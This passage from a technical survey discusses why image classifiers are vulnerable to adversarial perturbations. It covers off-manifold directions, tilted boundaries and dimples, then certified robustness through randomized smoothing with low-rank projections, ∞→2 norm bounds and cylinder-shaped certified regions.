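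They propose two remedies, neither of which needs more data. The first is to start with smaller weights. If the starting weights have standard deviation 1/(d√2), the off-subspace gradient at a data point is at most 1/√d. For d = 3,072, this makes the starting weights 78 times smaller and limits the gradient to 0.018. The second is to add a penalty of ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Each training step then multiplies ŵ_i by (1 − λ × step size). With λ = 0.0005 and a step size of 0.1, shrinking ŵ_i by a factor of 78 takes about 87,000 steps, or about 220 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

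To test the first remedy, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST images reduced to 32 principal components. They divided the starting weights of the first layer by increasing factors and attacked 200 points in each setting. Smaller starting weights increased the size of the perturbations needed for attacks off the subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

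Real images lie only roughly in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 principal components account for 95% of the variance, and the remaining 5% is enough to change weights in the other directions. A curved manifold can span all d dimensions even when k is small, and then no part of the weights is frozen. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

### Natural and unnatural attacks

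Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that networks remain vulnerable to off-manifold attacks even when trained to convergence. They distinguish natural attacks, which move an input within the data space towards another class and so would tend to change a person's answer too, from unnatural attacks, which move the input out of the data space and change only the network's answer.

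Their data form q clusters, each with a single label. Within a cluster, inputs vary in k dimensions. Each cluster has its own random shift, with standard deviation τ in each of the d coordinates, so the clusters lie on separate parallel flats. The shift is the same for every input in a cluster, so it helps predict the label. Earlier work on two-layer ReLU networks shows that, after long enough training, the weight vectors align with weighted sums of training inputs. Off the manifold, these sums contain the cluster shifts and a little noise, regardless of the initial weights. Haldar and colleagues call the resulting components "volatile biases". They act only as extra constants on clean data, but an adversary can change them.

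For balanced classes, the theorem gives an off-manifold attack whose size is at most of order

- k / (τ√(q(d − k))) in ℓ2;
- k√(log(d − k)) / (τ(d − k)) in ℓ∞.

The assumptions limit τ² to order k/d. At that limit, as d − k grows, the ℓ2 size settles at order √(k/q), the same order as for an on-manifold attack, while the ℓ∞ size falls towards zero, roughly like √(log d / d). For k = 20, going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet image size reduces the ℓ∞ bound about sixfold.

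The ℓ∞ size falls because a perturbation of fixed length has smaller entries when it is spread over more coordinates. This can also happen on the manifold, as the spread embedding showed. The theorem's ℓ∞ bound for on-manifold attacks does not shrink with d, but in the paper's simulations, which embedded the data in random directions, the ℓ∞ size of those attacks also shrank towards zero. The theorem's assumptions are also far from image data. With two clusters, the theorem requires the squared off-manifold length of a shift to exceed about 2,900, which puts k in the thousands, up to an unstated constant.

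The two groups disagree about how much the starting weights matter. Haldar and colleagues point out that in Melamed and colleagues' setting the off-subspace weights have no influence at convergence. This is correct in the limit, because the weights inside V grow without bound and the frozen off-subspace weights become negligible by comparison. But the weights inside V grow only logarithmically, so practical training can stop long before that. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights matter in finite training, but in their simulations small starting weights or a weight penalty improved robustness only slightly.

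Those simulations used k = 100 and 1,000 training examples, and raised the attack strength until accuracy fell to 10%. As d grew, the ℓ2 budget needed for off-manifold attacks shrank and eventually levelled off. A growing share of each unrestricted attack also pointed off the manifold. A further experiment added grey borders to MNIST images, which increases d without adding information or changing the distances between images. Convolutional networks trained on the padded images were easier to fool in both norms.

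The test on photographs used dogs and churches from ImageNet at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. Estimates of k hardly changed with resolution, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy on clean images, but accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell as resolution rose. Enlarging an image is similar to the copied embedding, in which averaging the copies stops an ℓ∞ adversary from gaining anything. The added weakness therefore probably comes from how the network learns to use the extra pixels. However, filters of fixed size cover a smaller part of the object at higher resolution, so the networks may also have learned different features.

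Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works because it replaces the data manifold with a tube of dimension d, which closes the gap, and that this is also why it needs many more examples. The tube's dimension alone does not imply that more examples are needed. For a linear classifier on a subspace, adversarial training against an ℓ2 adversary removes the off-subspace weights without any extra examples.

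### Slow learning in low-variance directions

Reducing images to their main principal components does not make networks robust in practice, which suggests that unused dimensions are not the whole problem. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* by redefining off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little, even if these directions carry information about the label.

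One example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak, a feature with low variance, separates the rest. The most robust boundary uses both features, but gradient descent takes much longer to learn to use the beak. The direction with the highest variance limits the step size. Near the optimum, each step then reduces the error in any other direction by a fraction roughly equal to that direction's variance divided by the highest variance. If the standard deviations differ by a factor of 100, this fraction is 1/10,000, and removing 99% of the error in the low-variance direction takes about 46,000 steps. Keeping only the high-variance components avoids the delay but discards information needed where the classes overlap.

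The paper proves slow convergence of this kind for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network. In its experiments with ordinary training, robustness improved greatly with long training and with second-order methods, which rescale each direction by its curvature. Batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations inside a network, reduced these gains. In this account, the lack of robustness comes from optimisation, and collecting more samples would not fix it.

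### Tilted boundaries and dimples

The classifier sign(x₁ + 10x₂) made no errors on points along the horizontal axis, although its boundary passed very close to them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, propose that such tilted boundaries cause adversarial examples in general. In their analysis of linear classifiers, weak regularisation lets the classifier overfit the training data by tilting its boundary. With strong regularisation, the classifier approaches the rule that assigns each input to the nearest class average, and adversarial examples are least severe. They also construct classes of images on which linear classifiers do not have adversarial examples, so linearity alone cannot explain the phenomenon.

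Tilting of this kind, unlike frozen weights, does depend on sample size. Suppose ordinary linear regression predicts labels of ±1 with residual standard deviation s, and the data have standard deviation σ in each of d − k directions that carry no information. For n much larger than d, the error in the weight for each direction is about s/(σ√n), so the useless part of the weight vector has length

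(s/σ)·√((d − k)/n).

With s = 0.5, σ = 0.01, d = 3,072 and k = 20, this is about 12 for 50,000 examples, and reducing it to 1 takes 7.6 million examples. The sample size needed to remove the tilt grows in proportion to codimension. A weight penalty larger than σ² can suppress most of the tilt without more data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also removes tilting along low-variance directions, which would explain why the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like parts of images.

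*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes a similar process for nonlinear networks. Training first brings the decision boundary close to the image manifold. It then bends the boundary into shallow dimples, so that in a cat-versus-dog classifier the boundary passes on one side of the manifold near cats and on the other side near dogs. If the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, shallow dimples are enough to fit the labels, but a short perpendicular step also crosses the boundary. On this account, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

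Plots of small networks trained on a line in the plane and on a plane in three dimensions show both phases. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary was already small at the start, fell during the first few epochs, and then fluctuated without falling further.

To study real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the image manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few latent values and reconstruct it. They varied each latent value slightly to find the local on-manifold directions, then split ℓ2 attacks into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The percentages below come from their average length ratios.

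| Data set | Latent values | Share of the attack's squared length on the manifold | Same share for a random direction | Length of an attack confined to the manifold, relative to an unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 7% | 2% | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3% | 4% | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 3% | 2% | 5.7 |

Attacks confined to off-manifold directions were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones. For the three data sets, the on-manifold part of an unrestricted attack accounted for 8%, 4% and 2% of its effect on the output.

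These results largely repeat a single measurement, so they are weaker evidence for steep perpendicular gradients than they seem. If a network is roughly linear near an image, the shortest attack follows the gradient. If a share f of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold, the on-manifold part of the attack produces a share f of its effect, and an attack confined to the manifold must be 1/√f times as long to have the same effect. The shares in the first column give predicted factors of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, close to the measured ones. The networks clearly responded to off-manifold directions, unlike a classifier that projects its input onto the manifold. But on MNIST and ImageNet, f is higher than for a random direction, so the networks were more sensitive to an average off-manifold direction than to an average on-manifold one only on CIFAR-10.

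The autoencoders also approximate the manifold only roughly. For CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.9, about 26 times the length of an unrestricted attack.

### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found support for the off-manifold account but also errors it does not explain. They built a data set of letters from 1,000 fonts with random rotations, shifts and other transformations, so the manifold was known exactly. Ordinary ℓ∞ attacks moved images off the manifold almost at right angles, and the nearest point on the manifold to an attacked image was almost always the original image. Results were similar on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image with 50 neighbouring images. In 784 dimensions, however, a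 random perturbation would also lie almost entirely outside the subspace that 50 images span.

They then searched for errors on the manifold by changing an image's latent values instead of its pixels. Where the manifold was unknown, they used a separate generative model for each class to keep the true label fixed. Successful attacks made changes such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

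Stutz and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are essentially generalisation errors, which more data reduce. But ordinary attacks were about as successful whatever the size of the training set. This fits the frozen-weights argument, in which examples on the manifold give no information about off-manifold directions. The experiment did not vary d or k, so it cannot show how either affects the sample cost.

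Later work found stronger on-manifold attacks. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, compared pixel attacks with attacks on the latent values of a generative model. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies that remained were:

| Training | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| On pixel attacks | 50.2% | 8.5% |
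| On latent attacks | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| On both | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other, so a defence that only removes off-manifold weakness would leave networks vulnerable to the other kind. The table does not show which kind is stronger at equal size, because the latent attacks had no limit on how far they could move an image in pixel space, and even a small change in latent values can move it a long way.

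Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second test on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, using ℓ2 attacks of equal budget. Attacks restricted to the 500 directions in which the data vary most reduced accuracy to 12%, while attacks restricted to the 500 in which the data vary least reduced it to 22%. The 500 high-variance directions approximate the data manifold poorly, because the manifold is curved and has an estimated dimension below 40, so most moves along them would leave it. But attacks restricted to the main principal components are still very effective, which agrees with the failure of principal components as a defence.

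### The inputs that a network assigns to a class

An attack succeeds when a region that the network assigns to another class lies within the allowed distance of the image. Salvatore and colleagues measured how widely such regions spread. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from uniform random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the class probability. They keep pixel values between 0 and 1 and stop when the probability passes 0.9.

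From the variances λ₁, …, λ_d of the samples along their principal components, they compute the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The ratio is d if the samples vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 95% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the samples looked like noise. For natural images of one class, it was about 10. On ImageNet, the ratio for a standard network exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528. For CLIP, which matches images with text, it was over 135,000, and a string of random letters produced about the same value as "a photo of a bedroom".

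As a simple model of why this might matter, suppose the region is a filled ellipsoid of dimension r, placed at random in the unit cube. The difference between two random points in the cube has variance 1/6 in each coordinate, so the d − r directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid contribute (d − r)/6 to the expected squared distance. For d = 3,072, this contribution is about 509 at r = 20 but only 2 at r = 3,060. The directions along the ellipsoid add to the distance if its radii are small.

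Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of ℓ∞ robustness, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and their regions were farther from random starting images. The most robust networks still had ratios of about 250, but a few of their classes had ratios near 100, and samples from some of these classes were recognisable as deer, dogs or horses. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness probably requires reducing the dimension of these regions to roughly that of natural images.

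The correlation does not establish that a lower dimension makes networks more robust. Nobody changed the dimension directly to test its effect on robustness, and adversarial training could improve robustness and reduce the participation ratio independently. One network had 43% robust accuracy even though its classes had participation ratios of about 1,400 to 3,000, so a good deal of robustness is possible without a low dimension. The comparison also leaves out networks whose defences obscure their gradients, because sampling them would have taken too much computation.

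The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, and is not strictly the dimension of the region where the network's probability exceeds 0.9. If the network's output is continuous, that region always has the full dimension d, because every input in it is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that also exceed 0.9. The same is true of a perfectly robust classifier, which must give the right label throughout a d-dimensional tube around the data. How evenly the samples spread depends partly on where they start. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. In a standard network, the samples pass the threshold after a short move, so they remain close to noise and keep a similar ratio, while in a robust network they have to move much farther. The measured dimension and the measured distance are therefore not independent.

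The confidence threshold is another difficulty. On correctly classified test images, robust networks typically have a confidence of 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for standard ones, so a threshold of 0.9 selects a much more extreme set of inputs for a robust network. Dividing all of a network's class scores by the same constant above 1, before converting them to probabilities, leaves every predicted label and the robust accuracy unchanged, but fewer inputs then pass the threshold, which can change the participation ratio.

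## Certified robustness from low-rank representations

Trained networks often respond to changes in directions along which the data hardly vary. A network that first projects its input onto a subspace cannot respond to changes in the directions it discards. Several groups have combined such projections with randomized smoothing, which gives each input a certified radius within which the classifier's answer cannot change. Projection enlarges the set of perturbations that these certificates cover. How much it helps depends on the dimension of a linear subspace that captures nearly all the variation in the images. That dimension is several hundred for CIFAR-10, while estimates of the intrinsic dimension k are at most about 35.

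### Majority votes under noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier f, such as a trained network. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P( f(x + ν) = c ),

where ν is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, restate a theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019: g gives the same answer at every point whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

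R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, the certified radius R is 1.16.

Moving x by a distance t moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by t. Among all two-class classifiers with the same p_A at x, the probability of the leading label falls most for the one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ), which reaches one half exactly at t = R. The probability falls less for every other classifier, so the theorem holds regardless of how f works.

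In practice, the method estimates p_A from a finite number of noisy copies of x, so it uses a lower confidence limit and abstains if the limit is too low. If f gives the same label to 100,000 copies, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of about 3.8σ. The number of copies does not depend on d, and they are used to evaluate a trained classifier, so they do not count as training examples.

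Certified accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. But a certificate applies only to one trained classifier and gives no information about how many examples robust learning needs. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" needs no training examples, has an unlimited certified radius everywhere, and reaches 10% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every budget. Testing a classifier is also much easier than finding it, since 10,000 test images are enough to estimate certified accuracy to within about one percentage point for any d.

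### The √d loss against ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so the simplest way to certify an ℓ∞ radius is to divide R by √d. For R = 1.16, this gives 0.021 on CIFAR-10, or about 5 brightness steps out of 255, and less than one step on inputs the size of an ImageNet image. In 2020, several groups asked whether a different kind of noise could avoid this loss.

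Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that independent, identically distributed noise cannot. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d coordinates and compares the sum with thresholds. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d, but an adversary who raises every coordinate by ε moves the sum by εd. A budget of order σ/√d is therefore enough to change the answer. For p_A of at least one half, the ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify for every base classifier is at most

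σ/(2√(2d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With the same numbers as before and d = 3,072, this limit is 0.064, about three times what Gaussian noise certifies. For noise drawn uniformly from a cube, the limit falls like 1/d and is below 0.0006 at the same standard deviation of 0.5.

Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution, including one whose coordinates depend on each other. Suppose smoothing must certify an ℓ∞ radius of ε whenever the leading label is ahead of the runner-up by more than a gap s, whatever the base classifier. Noise around x and noise around a perturbed input must then be hard to tell apart, since otherwise some base classifier would react to the difference. This forces the noise to spread widely along every permitted perturbation. In the ℓ∞ case, at least d/2 mutually perpendicular perturbations have the full length ε√d, and adding up the required spread by Pythagoras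 gives

average squared length of the noise ≥ (ε²d²/800)·(1 − s)/s².

The variance per coordinate must therefore grow in proportion to d. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do without using information about the base classifier, but the bound's constant is loose. With ε = 8/255 and s = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the bound requires noise of about 0.09 per coordinate, while Gaussian noise needs about 2.6. Noise of 0.09 is mild for pixel values between 0 and 1. For ImageNet-sized inputs, the bound requires 0.61, which is enough to hide much of the image.

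In their paper on low-rank representations, Awasthi and colleagues use the ∞→2 norm to convert ℓ2 guarantees into ℓ∞ guarantees. They cite a similar lower bound from 2020 by Yang and colleagues and point out that all these results concern the worst case. A base classifier that receives only a projection of the input may be unable to compute the sum of all coordinates, so the hard example of Kumar and colleagues does not apply to it.

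### Adding noise only where the images vary

Projection can help even against an ℓ2 adversary. If the images lie close to an r-dimensional subspace and P projects onto it, only the projected part of the noise reaches the classifier, and its length is about σ√r instead of σ√d. The noise level σ can then increase by a factor of √(d/r) before the projected noise is as large as the noise was without projection. Since the certified radius R is proportional to σ, it could grow by the same factor.

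Awasthi and colleagues apply this to the red, green and blue channels of CIFAR-10 separately. Each channel has 1,024 pixel values, and they keep the 200 leading principal components, with little reconstruction error. The factor is √(1,024/200), or 2.26. Projected Gaussian noise is still Gaussian inside the subspace, with the same standard deviation, so an ordinary smoothing program needs only one extra linear layer in front of the network.

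The training procedure has four steps:

1. Run principal component analysis on the images, without their labels, to obtain P.
2. Set the noise level to λ√(d/r) times the level of a comparable network without projection, where λ is a number to tune.
3. For each batch of images, use ten steps of projected gradient descent to search for ℓ2 perturbations that raise the loss of the smoothed classifier, which the program approximates with four random noise vectors.
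4. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

They compared the result with Salman and colleagues' 2019 method, which also trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier and was then the strongest for certified ℓ2 robustness. Both methods used a ResNet-32, a fairly small convolutional network. At a radius of 1.0 and a certified accuracy of at least 35%, the projected network had a natural accuracy (accuracy without an attack) of about 65%, compared with about 50% for the earlier method. At very small radii the earlier method was better, because projection removes some useful detail. These 2020 figures show what projection added to the methods of that time.

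Larger noise explains only a small part of the improvement. The best value of λ was about 0.5, so the noise in each remaining direction was only 0.5 × 2.26 = 1.13 times that of the earlier method. At equal p_A, this makes the radius 13% larger. The total length of the noise that reached the network was half that of the earlier method. The rest of the gain probably came from the network classifying these less noisy images more reliably, which raised p_A. A network without the extra layer could in principle learn to ignore noise outside the subspace, but the comparison suggests that training did not fully achieve this.

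The experiment also does not show whether projection reduces the number of training examples needed, because both methods learned from the same data sets and the researchers did not vary n. The value r = 200 per channel, or 600 in total, depends on how well a flat subspace approximates the images, and the projection lets noise through in each of those 600 directions, however small k is.

### Certificates in the cosine-transform basis

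For an ℓ∞ adversary, the certified radius of a projected classifier is at least R/‖P‖∞→2, so a useful projection must have a small ∞→2 norm as well as a low rank. Computing this norm exactly is NP-hard, and a search for bad perturbations might miss the worst one and certify a radius that is too large. Awasthi and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on this norm.

The square of the norm is the largest value of xᵀPx over all x with entries between −1 and 1. Suppose some nonnegative numbers y₁, …, y_d satisfy

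uᵀPu ≤ y₁u₁² + … + y_d u_d² for every vector u.

Since no entry of x exceeds 1 in size, xᵀPx is at most y₁ + … + y_d. Setting every y_i to 1 always works and gives the general bound √d. If P keeps only the first r coordinates, setting their y_i to 1 and the rest to 0 gives √r. Finding the y with the smallest sum is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve to any accuracy in polynomial time. The resulting bound exceeds the true norm by at most a factor of √(π/2), or about 1.25.

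Standard solvers are slow on a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, so the paper introduces a faster method. It assigns the coordinates weights that sum to d and rescales P by them. Multiplying the weights by the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled matrix gives a valid choice of y. The method then raises the weights of coordinates where the corresponding eigenvector's entries are too large, and repeats the calculation. Every round produces a valid bound, so stopping early is safe. About d·log d rounds are enough for a fixed accuracy.

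To find a suitable projection, they start with some ordinary principal components and fill the remaining dimensions using sparse principal component analysis, which favours directions with few large entries. They try several ways of dividing the 200 dimensions between the two kinds of component and keep the projection with the lowest certified norm, provided the reconstruction error is small enough.

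The projection uses the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Most natural images are sparse in this basis, with only a few large coefficients. On CIFAR-10, the certified norms for the three channels were 17.45, 17.51 and 17.39, which combine to √(17.45² + 17.51² + 17.39²) = 30.22. Without projection, the corresponding factor is √3,072, or 55.42. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.033 instead of 0.018, an improvement of 83%.

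A better search at the same rank could not have improved this by much more. Any 600-dimensional subspace has an ∞→2 norm of at least √600, or about 24.5, so the improvement over 55.42 is at most a factor of 2.26, the same factor that limited the gain in noise.

These ℓ∞ radii limit the change in each cosine coefficient, not in each pixel. The transform is a rotation, so it preserves ℓ2 norms but not ℓ∞ norms. If an adversary brightens all 1,024 pixels of one channel by 8/255, which is within the usual pixel budget, a single cosine coefficient changes by 32 × 8/255, or about 1.0. That is about 30 times the certified radius of 0.033. Projection would probably give almost no advantage in the pixel basis, because a subspace that preserves uniform changes in brightness contains a vector whose entries are all equal, so the projection's ∞→2 norm is √d.

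Awasthi and colleagues defend the cosine basis by arguing that an imperceptible perturbation should also be small in that basis. They changed a few randomly chosen cosine coefficients of CIFAR-10 images while keeping the images within 0.09 of the originals in pixel space. Changing one coefficient produced a visible pattern, which became fainter as they spread the change over more coefficients. This evidence, which consists of example images, supports adding a cosine budget to the usual pixel budget, but a certificate for the cosine budget alone does not cover standard pixel attacks.

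### How hard it is to find a suitable subspace

Ordinary principal component analysis minimises reconstruction error without constraining the ∞→2 norm. In *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019) also require the norm to be at most some number B. Even for r = 1, the resulting problem includes a version of sparse principal component analysis, which is computationally hard in the worst case.

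They show that an approximate solution can be found in polynomial time. Suppose a subspace of dimension r has norm at most B and loses a share e of the data's total squared length. For any a between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds a subspace of dimension at most r that loses at most (2 + a)·e and has norm at most order B/√a. With a = 1, the loss is at most 3e and the norm at most about 1.8B. None of these factors depends on r or d.

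The algorithm first searches over symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are between 0 and 1 and add up to at most r. Allowing fractional eigenvalues, rather than only the 0s and 1s of a projection, makes the search a convex problem. The algorithm then keeps only eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, at most r of them, and sets those eigenvalues to 1.

Dropping part of a matrix can increase its ∞→2 norm, so this last step could have increased the norm without limit. The proof therefore bounds the largest value of xᵀXx over the cube, where X is the matrix. For a projection, this value is the square of the ∞→2 norm. Dropping an eigenvector cannot increase the value, because each eigenvector contributes a nonnegative amount to xᵀXx. If the smallest eigenvalue the algorithm keeps is ½, raising the kept eigenvalues to 1 at most doubles the value.

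On CIFAR-10, Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues found 200-dimensional subspaces for each channel, again in the cosine basis, that captured more than 99% of the signal and had norms between 19 and 21. The later work's norms are lower, at about 17.4, but its subspaces lose up to 3.45% of the signal. The general algorithm is too slow for routine use, so the later work uses a sparse heuristic without the same guarantee.

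The norm also affects how well a learner can find the subspace when an adversary has altered the training data. Suppose every coordinate of every training input can change by up to τ. The 2019 algorithm can still find a suitable subspace for the original data, with an additional average squared error per input of order τ²B². No algorithm can avoid an error of this order, however many inputs it has. For inputs of length 1, the 2019 algorithm works when τ is well below 1/B, whereas ordinary principal component analysis may fail once τ reaches about 1/√d. With the CIFAR-10 bound of 30.22, these thresholds are 0.033 and 0.018, ignoring constants, so a large advantage requires a much sparser subspace.

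*Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies the same problem for Gaussian data. Its upper and lower bounds show that the ∞→2 norm of the true principal subspace essentially determines how well a learner can withstand ℓ∞ errors in the training set.

These results carry over to some classification problems. Suppose Gaussian inputs are labeled positive only if they lie on the correct side of each of k hyperplanes. Earlier algorithms use principal components to reduce this problem to k dimensions, and run in time polynomial in d for fixed k. Replacing that step with the robust version lets the learner tolerate ℓ∞ changes well below 1/B in both the training and the test data. Some limit of this kind is necessary even for one hyperplane, because an adversary with a budget much larger than 1/B can push most inputs across a hyperplane whose unit weight vector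 has ℓ1 norm B.

### Certified regions shaped like cylinders

A projected classifier is robust to more perturbations than the radius R suggests. It depends only on the projected input, so its prediction stays the same for every perturbation δ with ‖Pδ‖₂ ≤ R, however large the part of δ that the projection discards. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) describes this region as a cylinder, formed by extending a ball of radius R in the r directions that the projection keeps without limit along the d − r directions that it discards. If r = 1 and d = 2, the region is an infinite strip of width 2R.

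The same region surrounds each input of the earlier projected classifier. Awasthi and colleagues reported the largest ℓ2 ball and the largest ℓ∞ cube guaranteed to fit inside it. The ball has radius R, so the cylinder's extra length gives no further protection against an adversary with a full ℓ2 budget, who can use the whole budget to move across the cylinder's width.

To test whether the discarded directions matter in practice, Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a wide residual network trained with random noise but without projection. They restricted the attack to directions outside the leading principal components that accounted for 99% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN. With about four times the ℓ∞ budget, this attack was about as successful as an unrestricted one. Random noise of the same size was much less successful. At a budget of 32/255, people could still easily recognise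 the attacked images. The low-variance directions are therefore a real weakness, and the cylinder covers all of them if the projection discards them.

They compare certified regions by volume, counting only the part inside the unit cube of possible images. Their lower bound is

(volume of an r-dimensional ball of radius R) × (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−r),

where t measures how far from the centre of the cube the (d − r)-dimensional slice through x passes. It rests on a theorem that Vaaler proved in 1979: any slice through the centre of a unit cube has volume at least 1 in its own dimension. The certified region consists of many parallel slices, one for each point of the ball, and the last factor allows for the slices that miss the centre.

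The table gives median results for correctly classified test images. The baselines are standard smoothing and a method with ellipsoidal regions, for which Pfrommer and colleagues report an optimistic upper bound. To make the volumes easier to interpret, the table also gives the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball with the same volume.

| Data set and method | Accuracy | log₁₀ of the certified volume | Radius of a ball with that volume |
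|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard smoothing | 87.8% | −4377 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ellipsoids | 87.4% | −3881 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, projected (r = 450) | 85.8% | −3175 | 1.24 |
| SVHN, standard smoothing | 92.6% | −4280 | 0.54 |
| SVHN, ellipsoids | 91.2% | −4031 | 0.65 |
| SVHN, projected (r = 150) | 91.4% | −1578 | 4.1 |

A gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude in certified volume over standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 is an average factor of about 2.5 in each of 3,072 dimensions. This factor mainly reflects the number of directions that the projection discards. A larger R widens the ball but reduces the last factor in the volume formula, so Pfrommer and colleagues use a smaller radius when that improves the bound. The best radius is never more than r/(2d), which is 0.073 for CIFAR-10 and 0.024 for SVHN, whereas the certified radii were about 0.5, similar to those of standard smoothing. A classifier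 with a certified radius of only 0.073 would therefore have had the same volume bound on CIFAR-10.

Volume is also a poor proxy for robust risk, as the tube calculations showed. A region can have a very large volume because it extends far in directions an adversary would not choose. The relevant measure, for a given norm and budget, is the share of test inputs whose entire perturbation set lies inside the cylinder.

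### Data near several subspaces

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, study data in which each class lies close to its own low-dimensional subspace. A single subspace containing every class may have many more dimensions than any one class's subspace. The classifier has to identify which subspace a perturbed input came from, so one fixed projection is not enough.

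Pal and colleagues first ask more generally when a robust classifier can exist. For inputs in the unit ball and an ℓ2 budget ε, they show that low robust risk requires nearly all the probability of at least one class to lie in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−dε). The proof uses the fact that the points at least ε inside the region a classifier assigns to a class fill at most a share (1 − ε)^d of that region's volume. Such concentration does not require low intrinsic dimension, since a ball of radius 0.9 fills only 0.9^d of the unit ball but still has dimension d. They also assume that inputs lie at least ε from the edge of the unit ball, which already confines them to a comparably small share of its volume.

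A sufficient condition is more informative and extends the earlier result for tubes that do not overlap. A robust classifier exists if each class concentrates on its own set and little of its probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. This condition does not provide a method for finding the classifier.

For data near several subspaces, Pal and colleagues give a concrete classifier. It tries to write the input x as a combination of a few training inputs s₁, …, s_M, by choosing coefficients c₁, …, c_M that minimise

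|c₁| + … + |c_M| + (λ/2)·‖x − (c₁s₁ + … + c_M s_M)‖²,

where λ controls how closely the combination must match x. The problem has an equivalent geometric form. Each training input s_i defines a pair of walls, ⟨s_i, u⟩ = 1 and ⟨s_i, u⟩ = −1, and the points u between all these pairs form a polyhedron. The classifier finds the point of this polyhedron closest to λx, notes which walls that point touches, and takes a vote among the labels of the corresponding training inputs.

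Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) from class A and (0, 1) from class B, and the walls form a square with corners at (±1, ±1). With λ = 2, the input x = (0.9, 0.1) becomes (1.8, 0.2), and the nearest point of the square is (1, 0.2), on the right-hand wall. Only the first training input votes, so the answer is A. The same wall is nearest for every input whose first coordinate is at least 0.5 and whose second lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The adversary can therefore raise the second coordinate of x by almost 0.4, and the first by any amount, without changing the answer.

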